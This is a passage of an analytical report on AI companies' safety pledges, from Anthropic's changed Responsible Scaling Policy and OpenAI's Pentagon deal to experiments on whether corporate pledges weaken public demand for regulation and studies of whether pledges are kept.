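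Wishful thinking probably explains only part of the belief. Moskovitz and Gwern both cited conversations with the chief executive rather than rumours, and Anthropic's behaviour until 2024 fitted what they remembered. Claude 2, for example, was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. However, Gwern wrote nearly a year and a half after the conversation, when Moskovitz's view was already public, and reported "the same impression everyone else seems to have". People who have discussed a belief with one another for months may come to remember the original conversations as more definite than they were.

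The accounts are good evidence that Amodei talked about holding back, but weak evidence that he promised to do so whatever happened. They also can't show whether he later changed his mind, expressed himself badly or let people believe something convenient. Claude 3 may not have broken such a promise anyway, because Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. But Anthropic's later models have often led the field, so if the company ever had such a policy, it no longer follows it.

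### Whether Anthropic had defined its next safety level

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, led to disputes of a different kind, because everyone could quote the text. The early versions sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Each level paired a threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, with the safeguards a model would need beyond it. In September 2023 Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3, and made a "commit[ment] to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3".

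In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Lovely (2025) objected that the company still hadn't publicly defined ASL-4. A spokesperson first told him that the 2023 text was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

After Lovely published the article, Anthropic gave a stronger answer, pointing out that its current framework did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. One employee called Lovely's claim false and named two of them, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for AI that automates AI research. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Lovely replied that the 2023 commitment had been more demanding. It had also called for Anthropic to define "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is getting close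 to a threshold, before it trained an ASL-3 model.

The two sides meant different things by "define ASL-4". Anthropic had defined the thresholds, so it could judge whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 safeguards, but it had barely described the safeguards themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had intentionally left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined", which makes the employee's flat denial look too strong. Lovely's original claim was also too broad, because readers could not tell from it that the thresholds existed.

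Anthropic probably didn't break a promise that was in force. It had replaced the 2023 wording seven months before it released Opus 4. It also hadn't concluded that the model was over the ASL-3 threshold, and described the extra safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

Lovely's criticism of how the company announced the change was stronger. He asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that Anthropic couldn't simply change the policy at any time, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose changes and the board has to approve them, in consultation with an outside trust. That procedure may prevent careless revisions, but it doesn't ensure that readers learn when a promise is withdrawn. Lovely later corrected his article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in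 a marked-up PDF, linked from a page of past versions that didn't highlight it. A determined reader could have found the change there, but few people were likely to look.

### The promise to pause

Many more people knew about Anthropic's promise to pause. In the original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic scales faster than it can comply with the necessary safety procedures.

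Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the AI industry, described the promise more simply, saying that if Anthropic believed its tools had outgrown its ability to control them and keep them safe, "they would stop building them". She left out the word "temporarily" and changed the test from whether Anthropic could follow procedures it had written to whether it could control its models. A company might pass the first test and fail the second if its procedures were inadequate.

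The bigger difference concerned how long the promise would last. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy and had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that people easily got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Odysseus before the Sirens, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

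Karnofsky also says that a long voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. He wanted such policies to push companies to develop safeguards sooner, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He is an interested party recalling in 2026 what he intended in 2023, so his account deserves some caution. But he can cite METR's 2023 introduction to these policies, which suggested an escape clause allowing a developer to keep scaling if its competitors' models posed unacceptable risks. The developer would have to admit to its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

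METR's introduction helps explain what the idea's designers intended, but it doesn't override what Anthropic wrote in its own policy. GovAI also read the old text as a commitment to pause. Readers were right to think Anthropic had promised this, though they were wrong if they thought the promise would still hold if the company changed its mind.

Anthropic withdrew the general promise on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons. First, its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, the main example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels.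 It cited a RAND report that found the strongest standard for protecting model weights was "currently not possible".

Anthropic wrote that it could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. This counts in its favour, because a quietly weakened definition is harder to catch than a deleted promise. Karnofsky says more bluntly that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it to similar effect, and he didn't think Anthropic should pause while others carried on.

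A sceptic could reply that the promise was meant for exactly this situation, because people promise to pause when they expect pausing to be unattractive later. Karnofsky answers that a rigid promise can also force a company to do things that do little for safety. He says he would have argued for a "far less ambitious" first version if he had known that people would treat any loosening as dishonourable.

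The revision was also misread. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider it would no longer abide by its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" as barriers to releasing models. Both describe the main change fairly. But as of July 2026 Anthropic had kept an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", and its promise to delay when it has a clear lead still has substance, though it is narrower than the old one. Someone who concluded from the news that Anthropic had promised nothing about slowing down would be underestimating the new policy.

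### Employees and the military contracts

Employees who protested against military work in 2026 mostly didn't accuse their companies of breaking a written rule. In early March, after OpenAI had signed its agreement with the Pentagon, Altman told staff that they don't get to decide how the military uses the company's models in its operations. Some employees may have expected more of a say because OpenAI had just published three red lines and emphasized that staff with security clearances would be involved.

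The published terms let OpenAI keep control of its safety filters and end the contract after a breach. OpenAI could use these powers to enforce general limits, but they didn't give employees a veto over missions. An engineer who thought a particular airstrike was wrong but could find no breach of the terms had no more right to stop it than before the deal.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and hardware work, resigned that month. She said the company should have deliberated more about surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorization. Her complaint was largely about how OpenAI's leaders had reached the agreement, and none of the company's published commitments gave staff a right to be consulted. OpenAI could answer that its red lines covered both subjects. But the contract's language on weapons was weaker than the red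 line, so her concern didn't depend on misreading the company's commitments.

Shortly before OpenAI announced the deal, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter. They asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for mass domestic surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. Google staff also wrote to their own management asking for similar limits, much as Microsoft employees had protested against their company's work for the Israeli military.

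People don't usually ask for a limit they think they already have, so the letters suggest that many signatories understood the policies well enough. Those at Google would have been right to worry, because the company had dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance a year earlier. An employee who had joined because of the 2018 pledge might still have felt that Google owed her something. At OpenAI, the red lines that followed the letter resembled what the signatories had asked for, but the contract's clause on weapons didn't go as far.

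### Why insiders may hear more than the text says

Insiders' private sources of information can mislead as well as inform. Private assurances are the clearest example. An investor who hears a chief executive explain a strategy over dinner can hear the tone of voice and perhaps ask questions, so the strategy may seem firmer than one described on a website. But nobody has written down its conditions, and there is no later version to compare it with.

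Companies also make some of their promises while recruiting. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement was partly a job advertisement. In it, OpenAI told machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch", and linked to the open positions. The compute was part of the attraction. Wiblin suggested to Leike that the new team might have about the most compute per person of any, and although Leike corrected him, a researcher choosing between two employers could easily have thought the same. Someone who left a secure post for that team would naturally remember the 20% of compute as the team's, despite what OpenAI had written about other teams contributing.

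Employers benefit from such impressions even when they didn't intend them. Critics of Anthropic argued that it had little reason to correct the belief about the frontier, because safety-minded engineers were more willing to join a company they thought wasn't racing. There is no direct evidence that Anthropic left the belief alone for this reason. But a company that hears a flattering misunderstanding from job applicants is well placed to correct it.

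Where a rule is unclear, colleagues who trust each other's values may assume that they agree about what it requires. Karnofsky reports that some people at Anthropic believed the ASL-3 security standard required protecting the model weights even from technically sophisticated employees with authorized access to them, while others thought it didn't cover such insiders. Both groups could have asked the colleagues who wrote the standard.

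Insiders are more reliable witnesses to what a company did than to what it had promised. Kahn's sources knew their requests for chips had failed, but even they didn't know what the promised 20% meant. Agreement among insiders about a promise is also weaker evidence if they all learned of it from the same few conversations.

A strict reading of a commitment can still change what a company does. Anthropic worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief would struggle to copy its model weights. Karnofsky thinks the company probably would have met the lower of the two security standards without those controls.

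## Experiments on whether company pledges weaken demand for regulation

People who believe that AI companies already keep their technology safe may see less need for government regulation. The pre-emption effect is a fall in support for regulation caused by news that companies are regulating themselves. Researchers have tested for it in experiments, mostly using environmental promises about plastic, insecticides and cars, with conflicting results. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an AI company's safety pledge.

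### How a pledge could reduce demand for a law

The argument is that people who hear of a pledge conclude that someone is dealing with the problem, and then ask less of the government.

People often never hear of a company's pledge. Many American food retailers have promised to switch to cage-free eggs, but Caputo (2023) found that 56% of consumers didn't know whether their own grocery store had made such a promise. In experiments, researchers show the pledge to every participant, so the results probably overstate its effect on the public.

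Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, uses a simple model in which the public's demand for more regulation depends on how much good people think a further rule would do and what they think further action would cost. The more people think companies are already doing, the less good they expect from a further rule and the more they expect further action to cost. Both changes reduce demand for regulation. Suppose supermarkets have promised to replace most of their plastic packaging. A shopper who believes them may think that a ban would now remove very little plastic, and that the remaining plastic is the hardest to replace.

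To show that overreading a pledge weakens demand for regulation, an experiment has to show that the pledge's effect depends on what people think the company promised. Someone who takes an AI company's promise to test its models as a promise to hold back any that fail will overestimate what the company is doing, and may see less need for a law. But someone who understands the promise correctly may see just as little need for one, because the company is at least doing something. The misreading would then make no difference to the demand for regulation.

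### Broad but shallow promises

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz provide the best-known evidence that voluntary action by companies weakens demand for regulation. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, all groups that demand environmental regulation. They first asked people how much they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. Then they described what companies might do voluntarily and asked about the rules again.

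The voluntary programmes differed in depth and breadth. Companies would make their plastic containers from 70% recycled material in a deep programme and 30% in a shallow one. Either every company in the industry would take part, or only half.

Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company joined. In a 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported the effect "only when nearly all companies" took part. They dropped "only" from the published abstract, so programmes with fewer companies may have had some effect too.

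In an article for general readers, Malhotra (2019) illustrated the size of the effect with simulations of the political contest. Supporters of regulation won in 68% of simulated cases without a voluntary programme, 16% when the whole industry adopted a shallow programme, and 4% when it adopted a deep one. The shallow programme thus achieved about four fifths of the deep one's reduction. Programmes that only half the companies joined apparently made little difference, whatever their depth.

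These percentages show how often one side won, not that half of the participants gave up on regulation. In a close contest, a small shift in opinion can reverse the outcome. If 52 out of 100 voters want a ban and four of them change their minds, the ban loses 48 to 52.

The weak effect of depth is the closest that experiments have come to showing that people pay little attention to what a pledge covers, but it isn't clear evidence of overreading. The participants had the 30% figure in front of them. Some may have understood it and thought it was a decent start, while others may have had no idea whether 30% was a lot. Someone who knows the figure and stops wanting a ban is satisfied by very little but hasn't misread the pledge, unlike someone who believes that the containers will be entirely recycled.

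Participants did respond to the number of companies involved, which is also part of a pledge's scope. If people treat AI pledges the same way, mistakes about who signed a pledge may matter more than mistakes about its content. For example, a headline about "AI companies" making commitments to the White House could easily suggest that the whole industry had signed.

Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". (Greenwashing means exaggerating or lying about one's environmental record.) He suggested that outside bodies may need to audit companies' actions and publish the results.

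### A replication with a much smaller effect

Later experiments on ordinary Americans found much less. Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, a 2023 summary on Harvard's corporate governance forum, describe two studies with more than 2,800 participants. (ESG stands for the environmental, social and governance goals that companies set themselves.)

In the first study, Kim and colleagues tested whether Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste changed support for bottle bills, which are laws that make shoppers pay a refundable deposit on each bottle. Some participants read about the pledges and others didn't. Some also learned that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle bill, and others that it opposed one. Both accounts were true, because the company has supported bottle bills in some places and opposed them in others.

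Coca-Cola's pledges improved people's opinion of its morality and credibility, but they had no significant effect on support for bottle bills. They also didn't make the company more persuasive when it argued for or against a bill. A pledge can therefore improve a company's reputation without giving it much influence over public opinion of a law.

In the second study, Kim and colleagues tried to make a change in opinion as likely as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, because people may have less fixed views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on that issue. Participants read real marketing material about Walmart's efforts, along with support from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward about opposing it. The researchers then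 asked about banning the insecticides on lawns and gardens, banning them completely, and requiring labels.

Support for regulation was slightly higher, by about 3 points out of 100, among people who had read about Walmart than among people who hadn't. When Kim and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after reading, the increase was about 5 points.

The researchers explain this result with two beliefs that had opposite effects on support for regulation. After reading the material, participants were more likely to think that the insecticide problem was already being fixed, and people who thought so supported regulation less. The pre-emption argument relies on this belief. But participants also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, and people who thought that supported regulation more. If the first belief lowered support by 2 points and the second raised it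 by 5, support would rise by 3 overall. This explanation is less certain than the overall result, because the researchers randomly assigned what people read but not what they believed afterwards.

Overreading a pledge could strengthen either belief. Someone who thinks AI companies have promised to let the government test every model may see less need for a law because they assume the testing is already under way. Or they may decide that the companies could easily live with a law that requires it.

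Kim and colleagues also repeated Malhotra and colleagues' test of voluntary action by a whole industry. They found no effect in the full sample. When they looked only at people who had passed a manipulation check (a question that tests whether participants took in the information as intended), support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant.

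The Coca-Cola and Walmart results are compatible with the earlier ones, since each concerned a single company and Malhotra and colleagues had found their strongest effects when the whole industry joined. The replication is harder to reconcile because it covered a whole industry. One possible explanation is that many participants already assumed the industry was acting, because companies had by then advertised their ESG efforts so widely. In that case, the researchers told them nothing new.

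The original shift in opinion was also smaller than the simulations make it look. A fall of 2 points could decide a close contest even though it hardly changes the average answer.

People who answer the same question twice may also guess that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. The Walmart effect was larger in the before-and-after comparison, which is consistent with such guessing. But people answered twice in both tests of industry-wide action, so guessing can't explain why the results of those tests differed.

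Company pledges probably do little to weaken the general public's demand for regulation. Their effect on activists and officials is less clear because Kim and colleagues didn't test those groups. The researchers acknowledge that voluntary efforts might still give companies more credibility when lobbying regulators, or persuade campaigners to focus on companies instead of legislation. A few officials losing interest in a bill may matter more than a small change in public opinion.

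### Laws that copy the pledge

Pledges may also have different effects on support for different laws. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies on corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and selling cage-free eggs. News that companies had changed their practices could increase support for laws making those practices compulsory, though the effect depended on people's political orientation. Kim and colleagues, apparently describing this work, call the increase moderate and say it appeared particularly among conservatives.

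A law looks practical if it requires what a company already does. Malhotra and colleagues asked about much stricter laws, such as a ban on packaging that companies had only offered to make from recycled material. A pledge might therefore increase support for a law that matches it but reduce support for a stricter one. If so, a promise to test AI models could increase support for compulsory testing but reduce support for a ban on the most powerful models. The Walmart study only partly fits this idea, since support rose overall even though one of the three rules was a complete ban.

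### When people hear that a pledge is hollow

People who want less regulation because they believe a company's pledge might want more if they are told the pledge achieves little. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 on 2,112 people who, as a group, resembled Swiss voters.

Each participant read about either plastic packaging in shops or the emissions of imported cars. A comparison group read a neutral description of a Swiss parliamentary procedure, and a second group read about the companies' voluntary measures. In the version about shops, retailers promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, equal to almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste.

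A third group read the same text and then an extract from what looked like a magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The article on shops argued that disposable paper products were no better for the environment than plastic ones, and that such companies' claims were often "a bold lie". Kolcava hid the button for the next page for up to 20 seconds to encourage people to read carefully, and made those who failed a comprehension question read the text again.

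The accusation changed what people thought of the companies. On a scale from 1 to 7, people exposed to it rated voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective than the comparison group did. They also agreed less, by 0.48 points, that protecting the environment was in the companies' economic interest.

Participants' demand for laws hardly changed. Kolcava asked them whether companies should have to report publicly on their progress, and whether the law should drastically reduce the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars. The accusation had no significant effect on either answer compared with the neutral text. Compared with the text about voluntary measures alone, it raised support for compulsory reporting by 0.16 points, which was significant only at the 10% level.

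Lower faith in the companies did lead to more demand for laws among people on the political right and people who cared less about the environment. These groups supported regulation less to begin with, so their support had more room to rise. Among people on the left and people with strong environmental views, support for laws fell when they read about the voluntary measures, as the pre-emption argument predicts, and the accusation didn't raise it above the comparison group's level. Kolcava didn't assign people's political views, and comparisons among smaller groups are more likely to produce chance results.

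The accusation's effect also depended on its subject. People who read the accusation against car importers supported compulsory reporting 0.27 points more than the second group did. They also expected regulation to cost consumers less, which fits the model's prediction about M. On plastic, support for strict laws was already high, and the accusation made people see consumers as more responsible for the problem. Some may have decided to buy fewer packaged salads instead of asking for a law.

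An article that accuses companies of lying is a stronger treatment than a note explaining that a promise covers less than its headline suggested. If the accusation barely changed demand for laws, correcting news coverage of AI pledges may not change it much either. However, Kolcava suggests that people may respond differently when their own purchases give them little control over the problem. Consumers can avoid plastic, for example, but they can't do much about the risk that an AI model helps a stranger make a biological weapon.

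Explaining a pledge can also fail to help people understand it, before it has any chance to affect their politics. *Climate Pledges and Greenwashing* reports experiments on promises to become carbon neutral or reach net-zero emissions. People didn't know what the most common climate pledges meant, but they were willing to pay considerably more for products that carried them. Information about the pledges didn't change how much people would pay for gift cards from companies with pledges. In another study, researchers tracked the eye movements of 500 people looking at information about various products. The explanations of climate pledges attracted a lot of attention, but people understood the pledges no better and ended up more confused.

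That research measured what people would buy, not which laws they wanted. Being willing to pay for a promise without knowing what it means also isn't quite the same as believing it promises more than it does. But the results show that an unclear pledge can be valuable to the company that makes it, and that printing a definition beside the pledge may not help.

### The nearest experiments on AI

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how good and bad news about AI affects support for regulating AI companies. The 2,142 American participants read either nothing or one of four short texts. Two positive texts said AI could reduce energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more in combination with other policies. Two negative texts warned that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country. One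 text of each kind cited a scientific study or analysis, and the other cited a news article.

Participants then rated whether AI companies should face stricter environmental regulation, on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was about 42 among people who had read nothing. The positive texts lowered the average by 4.2 points, and the negative ones raised it by 5.4.

The evidence for lower support for regulation is weak, although the abstract reports it without qualification. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the direction they predicted, and even then the drop was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069). The positive text that cited a news article did significantly reduce support, by 6.0 points. This is weak evidence that journalists are more persuasive than scientists, because the source of the message made little difference to almost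 every other outcome.

A drop of 4.2 points on a 200-point scale equals about 2 points out of 100, roughly what Kim and colleagues found among the people who passed their check. The positive texts improved people's beliefs about AI's environmental impact by much more, 20.5 points. As in the Swiss experiment, most of the change in belief didn't carry over into views on regulation.

These texts, though, described what AI might do for buildings and contained no company pledges. Readers therefore had no signatories, exceptions or end date to misunderstand, and no company could later break its word. A pledge also provides information about a company's intentions, which can make a law seem either less necessary or easier to pass. People who are relaxed about AI's use of electricity may still worry about dangerous models.

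The positive texts were about energy use in buildings, but people who read them also became more willing to pay for a subscription to a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". If so, people may overread a promise about one kind of model and feel reassured about all of them.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted AI companies more tended to support strong regulation less, but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for how risky they thought AI was. This fits the idea that trust reduces demand for rules by making AI seem less dangerous. The study can't show causation, however, since people may trust the companies because they already think AI is safe.

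Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation. Their analysis also took perceived risk into account, so this finding doesn't contradict the other study.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's main experiment, 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of imaginary AI policies. The policies varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose policies that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than policies that put innovation first. They also preferred governments to companies, but only by about a quarter as much. People in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and for AI in the workplace, people overall had no clear preference between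 government regulation and self-regulation.

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, by contrast, American voters preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review by a wide margin. The questions and samples differ, but people may care less about who is in charge when they can also ask for safety directly. If so, a pledge that convinced people companies would put safety first might satisfy some of them. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't show anyone a pledge, so their results can't confirm this.

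### How to test overreading directly

An experiment on overreading could use the 2023 Bletchley statement on safety testing, because the published text and real headlines about it already differ. Researchers would randomly divide people into four groups:

1. The first group reads a neutral text about an AI company that mentions no commitments.
2. The second reads an accurate summary, in which companies acknowledge that models should undergo testing before and after release but don't promise any government access.
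3. The third reads a short report, based on real coverage, in which companies agree to let governments test new models before release.
4. The fourth reads the same report followed by a correction that explains what the companies actually accepted.

All participants would then rate their support for two laws, one requiring government testing and a stricter one letting the government block a release. Afterwards they would answer questions about specific cases, such as whether a company could refuse a government test without breaking its pledge. The researchers would count "not sure" as a separate answer to avoid mistaking ignorance for reading too much into the pledge.

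Suppose average support for compulsory testing is 70 out of 100 in the first group, 69 in the second and 64 in the third. The accurate pledge has then lowered support by 1 point, and the exaggerated report has lowered it by another 5. If answers to the case questions confirm that the third group believed the company had promised access, overreading is the likely explanation for those 5 points. But if support is 64 in both the second and third groups, the pledge has the same effect whether or not it is exaggerated, and correcting the headlines wouldn't help. The fourth group would show whether a correction restores support or only confuses people.

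The first group is necessary because people who read nothing about safeguards still have assumptions about them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked members of the public to imagine a company whose AI model had feelings. Those who read that the company had no safeguards against the model's suffering judged the project quite differently from those who read nothing about safeguards, who apparently had not assumed that there were none.

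Researchers would need about 1,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, if answers varied as much as they did in the Walmart study. In that study, 3 points was about a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary, which implies a standard deviation of about 21 points. Brodeur and colleagues aimed for at least 394 people per group, which would be enough to detect a difference of about 4 points but would often miss one of 2.

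A second stage could measure how people react when a company doesn't act as they expected. Some participants in each group would read that a company had released a model without letting the government test it first. Those who had read the exaggerated report would see a broken promise, while those who had read the accurate summary would see a company falling short of a principle it had endorsed. If those who saw a broken promise were angrier, exaggerated reports might reduce demand for regulation at first and increase it later.

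## Studies of whether pledges are kept and whether anyone notices

A company can lose public support over a broken promise only if people find out about it. The best evidence on how often they do comes from climate policy, where companies promise to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by a set amount before a set year. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) examined how many of 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020 had met them, how many had disclosed the result, and whether those that failed had faced any consequences.

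### What happened to the emissions targets

The companies had reported their targets to CDP, an organization that collects data on firms' climate plans. Jiang and colleagues included only substantial targets, meaning those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. They then sorted the companies by what each had last reported to CDP.

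| Outcome | Last report on the target | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | Complete | 633 (61%) | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | Incomplete, in the 2021 survey | 88 (8%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | Incomplete, before the 2021 survey | 320 (31%) | 0 | 0 |

These are the companies' own reports, although the researchers confirmed that companies in the failed group had cut their emissions less. A company with several targets counts as failed if it missed any of them, but as a success if it met one and stopped reporting on another.

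Some companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones for a later year, so a disappearance isn't always a hidden failure. To see how many would have failed, Jiang and colleagues looked at the companies that had promised to cut their total emissions, rather than emissions per unit of output, and compared those promises with 2020 emissions. About 63% of these companies would have missed their targets. If that share held for all 320 companies, around 200 failures would be missing from the official count of 88. Only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic can't explain most of them.

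Companies that failed seldom drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Of these, 26 acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "failed" or "missed". All three failures that reached the news were ones the companies had admitted, and every company that issued a press release about a success got coverage. Journalists seem to have relied on what companies told them.

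The counts of news stories are rough, since the researchers searched for keywords in headlines and would have missed an article that mentioned a failed target further down. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, an earlier version of the study by Lu, Kim and Jiang, found only 14 articles about successes. Both versions found three failures in the news.

### Rewards for announcing and penalties for failing

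Jiang and colleagues looked for four kinds of penalty: a fall in the share price, more shareholder proposals on the environment, worse media sentiment, and lower environmental scores from two rating agencies. For share prices, they examined the three days around the release of the CDP data, the company's sustainability report or a news story. For the other three, they compared changes at companies that had failed with changes at those that had succeeded. If the average rating rose from 60 to 62 among companies that failed and from 60 to 65 among those that succeeded, the 3-point difference would count as the penalty for failing, even though both groups improved.

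They found no statistically significant penalty for companies that missed their targets as a whole. When they separated the failures by ambition, one agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed easy targets. They also tested whether investors had reacted earlier, when companies reported slow progress, and whether the pandemic had served as an excuse, but neither explained the lack of a penalty.

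The study could still have missed a small penalty, because it covered only 88 companies. The test of shareholder proposals is especially weak because it included only American companies, and just 16 of those had failed.

When companies announced the same targets years earlier, their share prices didn't move, but long-term media sentiment improved and both agencies raised their environmental scores. The media covered the announcements of 89 companies and the results of 51.

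Two of the three failures in the news suggest how more attention might have affected companies. Articles about FedEx and Kraft Heinz put the missed target in the headline, and over the following two weeks or so their shares did about 4% and 6% worse, respectively, than expected from the market's movements. Both companies received shareholder proposals on the environment the next year. Two cases can't show that the articles caused any of this, but both companies had been open about failing, and Jiang and colleagues worry that such companies may suffer more than those that hide their failures.

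A sustainability trade publication, Trellis, then misreported the study. Its article *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reported that "just 88 companies would go on to hit their targets" and that 633 had failed, which reverses the two numbers. A reader would think that 8% of the companies had met their targets, when 61% had, at least by their own account.

### What the White House scores measure

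Nobody seems to have run a similar study of how the press and investors react when an AI company's pledge lapses. Researchers have mostly studied whether the companies did what they promised. Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with four.

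The promise to "empower" trust and safety teams shows how much the scorers had to decide for themselves. They awarded the point if a company explicitly identified such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources, the authority to deal with risks, or both.

Only Google and Inflection passed. Wang and colleagues credited them with making trust and safety assessments part of the pre-launch process and letting their teams use a full range of tools to block malicious users. Adobe had described an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but the scorers saw no clear evidence that the company had empowered a trust and safety team. Anthropic also received no credit for making safety work a company-wide goal.

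These are sensible decisions, but the White House text requires none of them. Adobe could have passed if the scorers had accepted any team that works on AI harms. Under a stricter rule requiring the power to stop a launch, Google and Inflection might have failed, since a team can assess a product before launch without being able to block it. A journalist who reported that 14 of 16 companies broke their promise to empower these teams would be attributing the researchers' definition to the companies.

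Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of 480 decisions, about three quarters. They say the ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement, and the whole team settled the differences by discussion. They also gave companies credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

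Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. The indicators covered whether a company stored its weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited access to staff who needed it. Eleven companies scored zero. A company with good security may still score poorly because it prefers not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues also think this commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

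The scoring was more generous on watermarking. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for it, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92%. Anthropic got four of its 24 points for marking content it didn't produce.

Even the 17% is uncertain. The abstract gives that figure, but the results section gives 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has a score of zero in the text but full marks in the table of scores. In the published conference version, Wang and colleagues also give the overall average as 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. These discrepancies don't change the ranking much, but two journalists could accurately quote different numbers from the same paper.

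The bigger risk is that readers mistake the scores for rates of kept promises. A zero may only mean that the company disclosed nothing, and a point doesn't prove that the company acted because of its pledge. For example, every signatory reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies, perhaps because they already followed more of these practices when they signed.

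Some companies interpreted their own promises generously. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, as evidence that it was keeping the commitment on outside reporting. Salesforce got no point because it didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta argued that publishing information about its models fulfilled the promise to share information with other companies and governments. The promise's wording doesn't clearly rule out that interpretation, but the scorers counted only information that wasn't already public.

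### The 2024 election pledges

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. Their eight commitments included developing ways to label AI-generated material and telling the public about their work. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examines what they reported over the following year. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, had praised the companies for signing, but its staff also called the promises "entirely unenforceable" at the time.

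The companies had three opportunities to report on their commitments: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update on the accord's website, and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% answered Warner, but fewer than half used either of the other two, even though one of the eight commitments was about transparency. Across all three, the companies that replied addressed about two thirds of the commitments on average.

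Some replies were very general. The social media platform X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but didn't describe anything they did. The Brennan Center asked Amazon about the election accord and the White House commitments together. The reply from Amazon (2025) discussed encryption, red-teaming and watermarks but never mentioned elections.

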